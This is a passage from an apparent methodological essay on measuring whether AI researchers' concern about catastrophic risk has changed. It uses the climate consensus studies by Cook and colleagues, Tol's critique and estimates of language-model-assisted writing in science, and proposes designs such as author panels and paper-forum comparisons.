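To show that anyone changed their mind, a survey has to cover the same people each time, because the average can also fall when new people join the field. In the invented example, the arrival of outsiders cuts the share of papers by concerned authors from 66% to 39%, and a survey of the field would find much the same drop.

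Changes of topic can affect how often the phrase appears, much as changes of author can. Suppose the phrase appears in 30% of theoretical safety papers and 5% of papers on training chatbots. If the field goes from an even split to one theoretical paper in ten, the phrase falls from 17.5% of papers to 7.5%. A researcher can check for this by calculating what the later share would have been with the earlier mix of topics. But this correction can hide a real change of belief, since someone may switch to chatbots because they no longer expect a disaster.

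Caution and familiarity are the hardest pair of explanations to tell apart by counting, because in both cases authors stay worried but stop saying so. The two differ in where authors stop mentioning the risk. A cautious author leaves extinction out of a conference paper and discusses it on a forum where readers already take it seriously. An author who thinks the point is too obvious to repeat tends to leave it out on the forum and mention it in the paper.

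Familiarity is not a very plausible explanation for machine learning as a whole, since a third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem by name. It could still apply to safety researchers, who have little reason to explain to one another why deceptive models would be dangerous.

### A test from climate science

Climate researchers have already compared the views expressed in abstracts with authors' ratings of their own papers. For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science judged whether each abstract endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, rejected it, or took no position. Two volunteers rated each abstract without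 seeing the authors, journal or date. The team also emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, based on the full text. About 14% replied, and they rated 2,142 papers.

The volunteers found no position in 66.4% of the abstracts, while the authors found none in 35.5% of the papers they rated. Comparing the two groups on the same 2,142 papers is fairer, and the gap is nearly as large.

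| The same 2,142 papers | Volunteers, from the abstract | Authors, from the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 36.9% | 62.7% |
| No position or undecided | 62.5% | 35.5% |
| Rejects it | 0.6% | 1.8% |

These results imply a disclosure rate of about 46%. Authors said that 1,342 of their papers endorsed human-caused warming, but the volunteers saw no position in the abstracts of about 720 of those. That leaves about 620 papers that visibly endorsed it in the abstract. So more than half of the endorsements were missing from the abstract, even in papers that matched a search for global warming.

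The opposite error was also common. The volunteers saw an endorsement in 791 abstracts, but the papers' authors confirmed only 620 of these and rated nearly all of the other 170 or so neutral. Those 170 are about a fifth of the 800 papers that did not endorse the view according to their authors, so *u* was about 0.21 here, and *d* was about 0.46. The abstracts did carry information about the papers, but much less than the simple version of the equation assumes.

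The share of abstracts with no position rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year, while the authors' ratings of their own papers showed no clear trend. Anyone counting explicit statements in abstracts would have seen statements about human-caused warming become less common over two decades, even though agreement increased slightly among abstracts that took a position. Cook and colleagues cite the historian Naomi Oreskes, who argues that scientists mostly discuss questions that are still open. Skeptical Science's *The Consensus Project self-rating data now available* makes the same point with geography papers, few of which mention in the abstract that the Earth is round.

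### The criticism and the reply

The economist Richard Tol published the main criticism in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014). He argued that the team had mistaken a trend in the mix of papers for a trend in endorsement. Among papers that take a position, about 99% of those on the impacts of climate change and on cutting emissions endorse human causes, compared with 93% to 94% of those on methods and past climates. The first group made up a growing share of the total, which would raise the average even if the rate within each group stayed the same. When Tol separated the two groups, neither showed a significant upward trend.

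He also objected that an expert on carbon taxes who mentions human-caused warming isn't providing evidence about its cause, because academics usually accept the consensus on topics peripheral to their own work. The same could be true of an engineer who opens a paper on chatbots with a conventional sentence about the dangers of advanced AI.

He also complained that the volunteers' rating differed from the author's for 63% of papers, and that the authors who replied were not representative of the whole sample. After correcting for rating errors, he put agreement at 91% instead of 97%. He still wrote that he had no doubt the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

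Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, traced the 91% to an arithmetical mistake. Tol had assumed that errors were distributed the same way across all rating categories, which turned about 300 neutral abstracts into rejections. The volunteers had found only 78 rejections in total, and only 1.8% of their disagreements about neutral abstracts had been resolved as rejections. When Cook and colleagues used the observed pattern of errors, agreement stayed at 97%, plus or minus one percentage point. They also argued that ratings of abstracts and full papers should be expected to differ, but that the differences rarely reversed a paper's position. When authors rated their own papers, they classed only 1.4% of those with endorsing abstracts as rejections.

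The reply is convincing about the level of agreement, but it doesn't answer the point about composition. Tol's evidence on that point isn't conclusive either, because the overall upward trend was only borderline significant and dividing the papers into smaller sets makes any trend harder to detect. Still, the growth in papers on impacts and emissions was real, and it would have pushed the average up by itself. The climate record therefore contains a composition effect, as well as papers whose silence doesn't indicate disbelief.

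The comparison with AI has limits. The authors rated their papers rather than their opinions, so a climate scientist who is sure that humans are warming the planet could correctly rate a paper on measuring ice as neutral. The disclosure rate for beliefs must therefore be lower than 46%. The climate searches also returned only papers that mentioned warming, whereas a typical machine learning paper has no reason to mention catastrophe.

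Researchers also disagree far more about the probability that AI causes extinction than about climate change. Almost every climate paper that took a position took the same one, so Cook's team could reasonably assume that silence wasn't dissent, whereas silence in a machine learning paper is compatible with almost any opinion.

### Text written with language models

Since the release of ChatGPT, some of the words in a paper may come from a language model that drafted or polished it. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared word frequencies in 1.1 million papers with those in human and machine-written text, and estimated that by September 2024 models had modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts. Such estimates depend heavily on which models and prompts researchers use to produce the machine-written examples. Two teams that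 studied computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 35% and 18%.

Another method needs no such examples. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that had suddenly become more common than earlier trends predicted, and concluded that authors had used models on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. Using a refined version of the method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found that by December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help.

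The word "these" shows how the refined method works. From its use between 2018 and 2022, the team expected it in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. If *q* is the observed share, *p* the expected one and *β* the share of abstracts that models had edited, then

*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) = 0.17/0.67 ≈ 25%.

The bound would equal the true share only if every edited abstract contained "these". An edited abstract is much more likely to contain at least one of several hundred telltale words, so searching for any of them brings the bound closer to the true share.

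All these methods rely on an estimate of what authors would have written without language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) points out that nobody has been able to observe this since November 2022. The same problem affects risk language, because frontier-safety papers multiplied in these years, and language models became a subject of the research and a tool for writing it up at about the same time.

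The effect on phrases like "existential risk" is probably smaller than these percentages suggest, because language models mainly change style. Kobak and colleagues found that the words that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic, such as "delves" and "underscores", whereas those that surged during the pandemic were nearly all about the disease. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 14,484 common words in 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines. After 2022, 796 words surged and 199 declined, with the strongest changes in computer science. The density of scientific terms kept rising, much as it had before.

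Another 71 words rose and then dropped. "Delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. No scientist had to change a belief for this to happen. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the drop to newer models and to authors who had learned to recognise machine-written prose. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found that "furthermore" rose steeply in arXiv abstracts and then returned almost to its old trend, probably because some newer models use it less.

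Model-written text can inflate counts of broad risk terms more than counts of specific ones, because some broad terms are also used for style. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 100 adverbs that models overuse when they write peer reviews, including "robustly" and "maliciously". A search for words that begin with "robust" would count a paper in which a model had added "robustly" to a sentence about accuracy.

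Authors also seem to use models most in the parts of a paper where they explain why the work matters. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model's help in 68% of discussion sections and 32% of methods sections, comparing passages of equal length. A model that drafts such a passage could add a sentence about safety that the author would not have thought of, or replace "extinction" with a milder word.

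If models insert a rare phrase even occasionally, their insertions would outnumber its other uses. Suppose, for illustration, that authors use models on half of 12,000 abstracts and that the models insert a given risk phrase into 2% of those. That would add 120 papers to a count that might otherwise be 30.

A simple experiment could measure this. Geng and colleagues had several models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from the months before ChatGPT to see which common words the models add or remove. Someone could do the same with old safety abstracts and count "catastrophic", "extinction" and "safety" before and after. If the counts barely changed, researchers could largely ignore the problem for abstracts that models had only polished. Abstracts that models wrote from an author's notes would need a separate test.

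### Designs that could tell the explanations apart

The most obvious improvement is to follow the same authors over time. A study could compare how often each person who published at the main venues in both 2018–2020 and 2024–2026 used the phrase in the two periods. If these authors also came to use it less, newcomers could not fully explain the decline. Changed beliefs would be an unlikely explanation if the phrase became rarer in the field as a whole but not among these authors.

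Such a study would cover only a small part of the field, because so many of today's authors are new. Those who stayed may also differ from those who left. A worried researcher who joined a company that publishes little would drop out of the comparison without changing their mind. The study should probably use first authors, because senior researchers put their names on many papers that their students write, although few people remain first authors for eight years.

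Comparing versions of a single paper holds the author and topic fixed. An author's view of extinction is unlikely to change much in the few months between a preprint and the final conference version, so changes in wording mostly reflect reviewers, page limits or the intended readers. Geng and colleagues worked with dated copies of arXiv's catalogue from August 2020 to March 2026. Anyone could search these for abstracts that gained or lost a risk phrase, though the full texts would matter more.

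If authors delete passages about catastrophic risk after review much more often than they add them, caution is a likely cause. Authors can also add such passages after review, as happened with Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization. This comparison can't detect authors who censor themselves before posting anything.

Comparing papers with forum posts about the same project is a better way to distinguish caution from familiarity as explanations for the vocabulary trend. A systematic study would need to cover many more authors than Hendrycks. It would start with a list of accepted safety papers and find every author who also described the work on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. Readers who don't know the source of each text would then judge whether it gives catastrophe as a reason for the research.

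If authors are cautious about mentioning catastrophe in papers, their forum posts should mention it more often than their papers do. If they think it is too obvious to state, their papers should mention it more often. If they have stopped believing in it, mentions should decline in both. But authors may play up extinction for forum readers, just as they play it down for a conference. The comparison would also miss researchers who never post on these forums, who are probably the large majority.

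Only a survey linked to papers would measure concern and disclosure separately. The survey team would randomly sample authors from the conference programmes, regardless of their papers' content, and ask each for a probability of catastrophe. With permission, they would search each respondent's papers for risk language. They could also use Cook's method and ask authors whether a particular paper is meant to reduce catastrophic risk and, if so, why the abstract doesn't mention it.

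A survey the size of AI Impacts' 2023 one would be large enough, since about 1,000 of its respondents would count as concerned. If 5% of them had used the phrase in a recent paper, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to notice if the disclosure rate later halved. But the survey would include only people willing to have their views compared with their papers, who may be unusually open about their worries.

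Asking the same people again a few years later would show whether they had changed their minds. It would not show what researchers believed in 2016 or 2022, and asking them now about those years would be unreliable because people remember their old opinions badly. The most promising source for those years is the surveys that AI Impacts has already run. The organisers could compare the answers with what the same people were publishing at the time, if they still know who gave which answers and the respondents agree.
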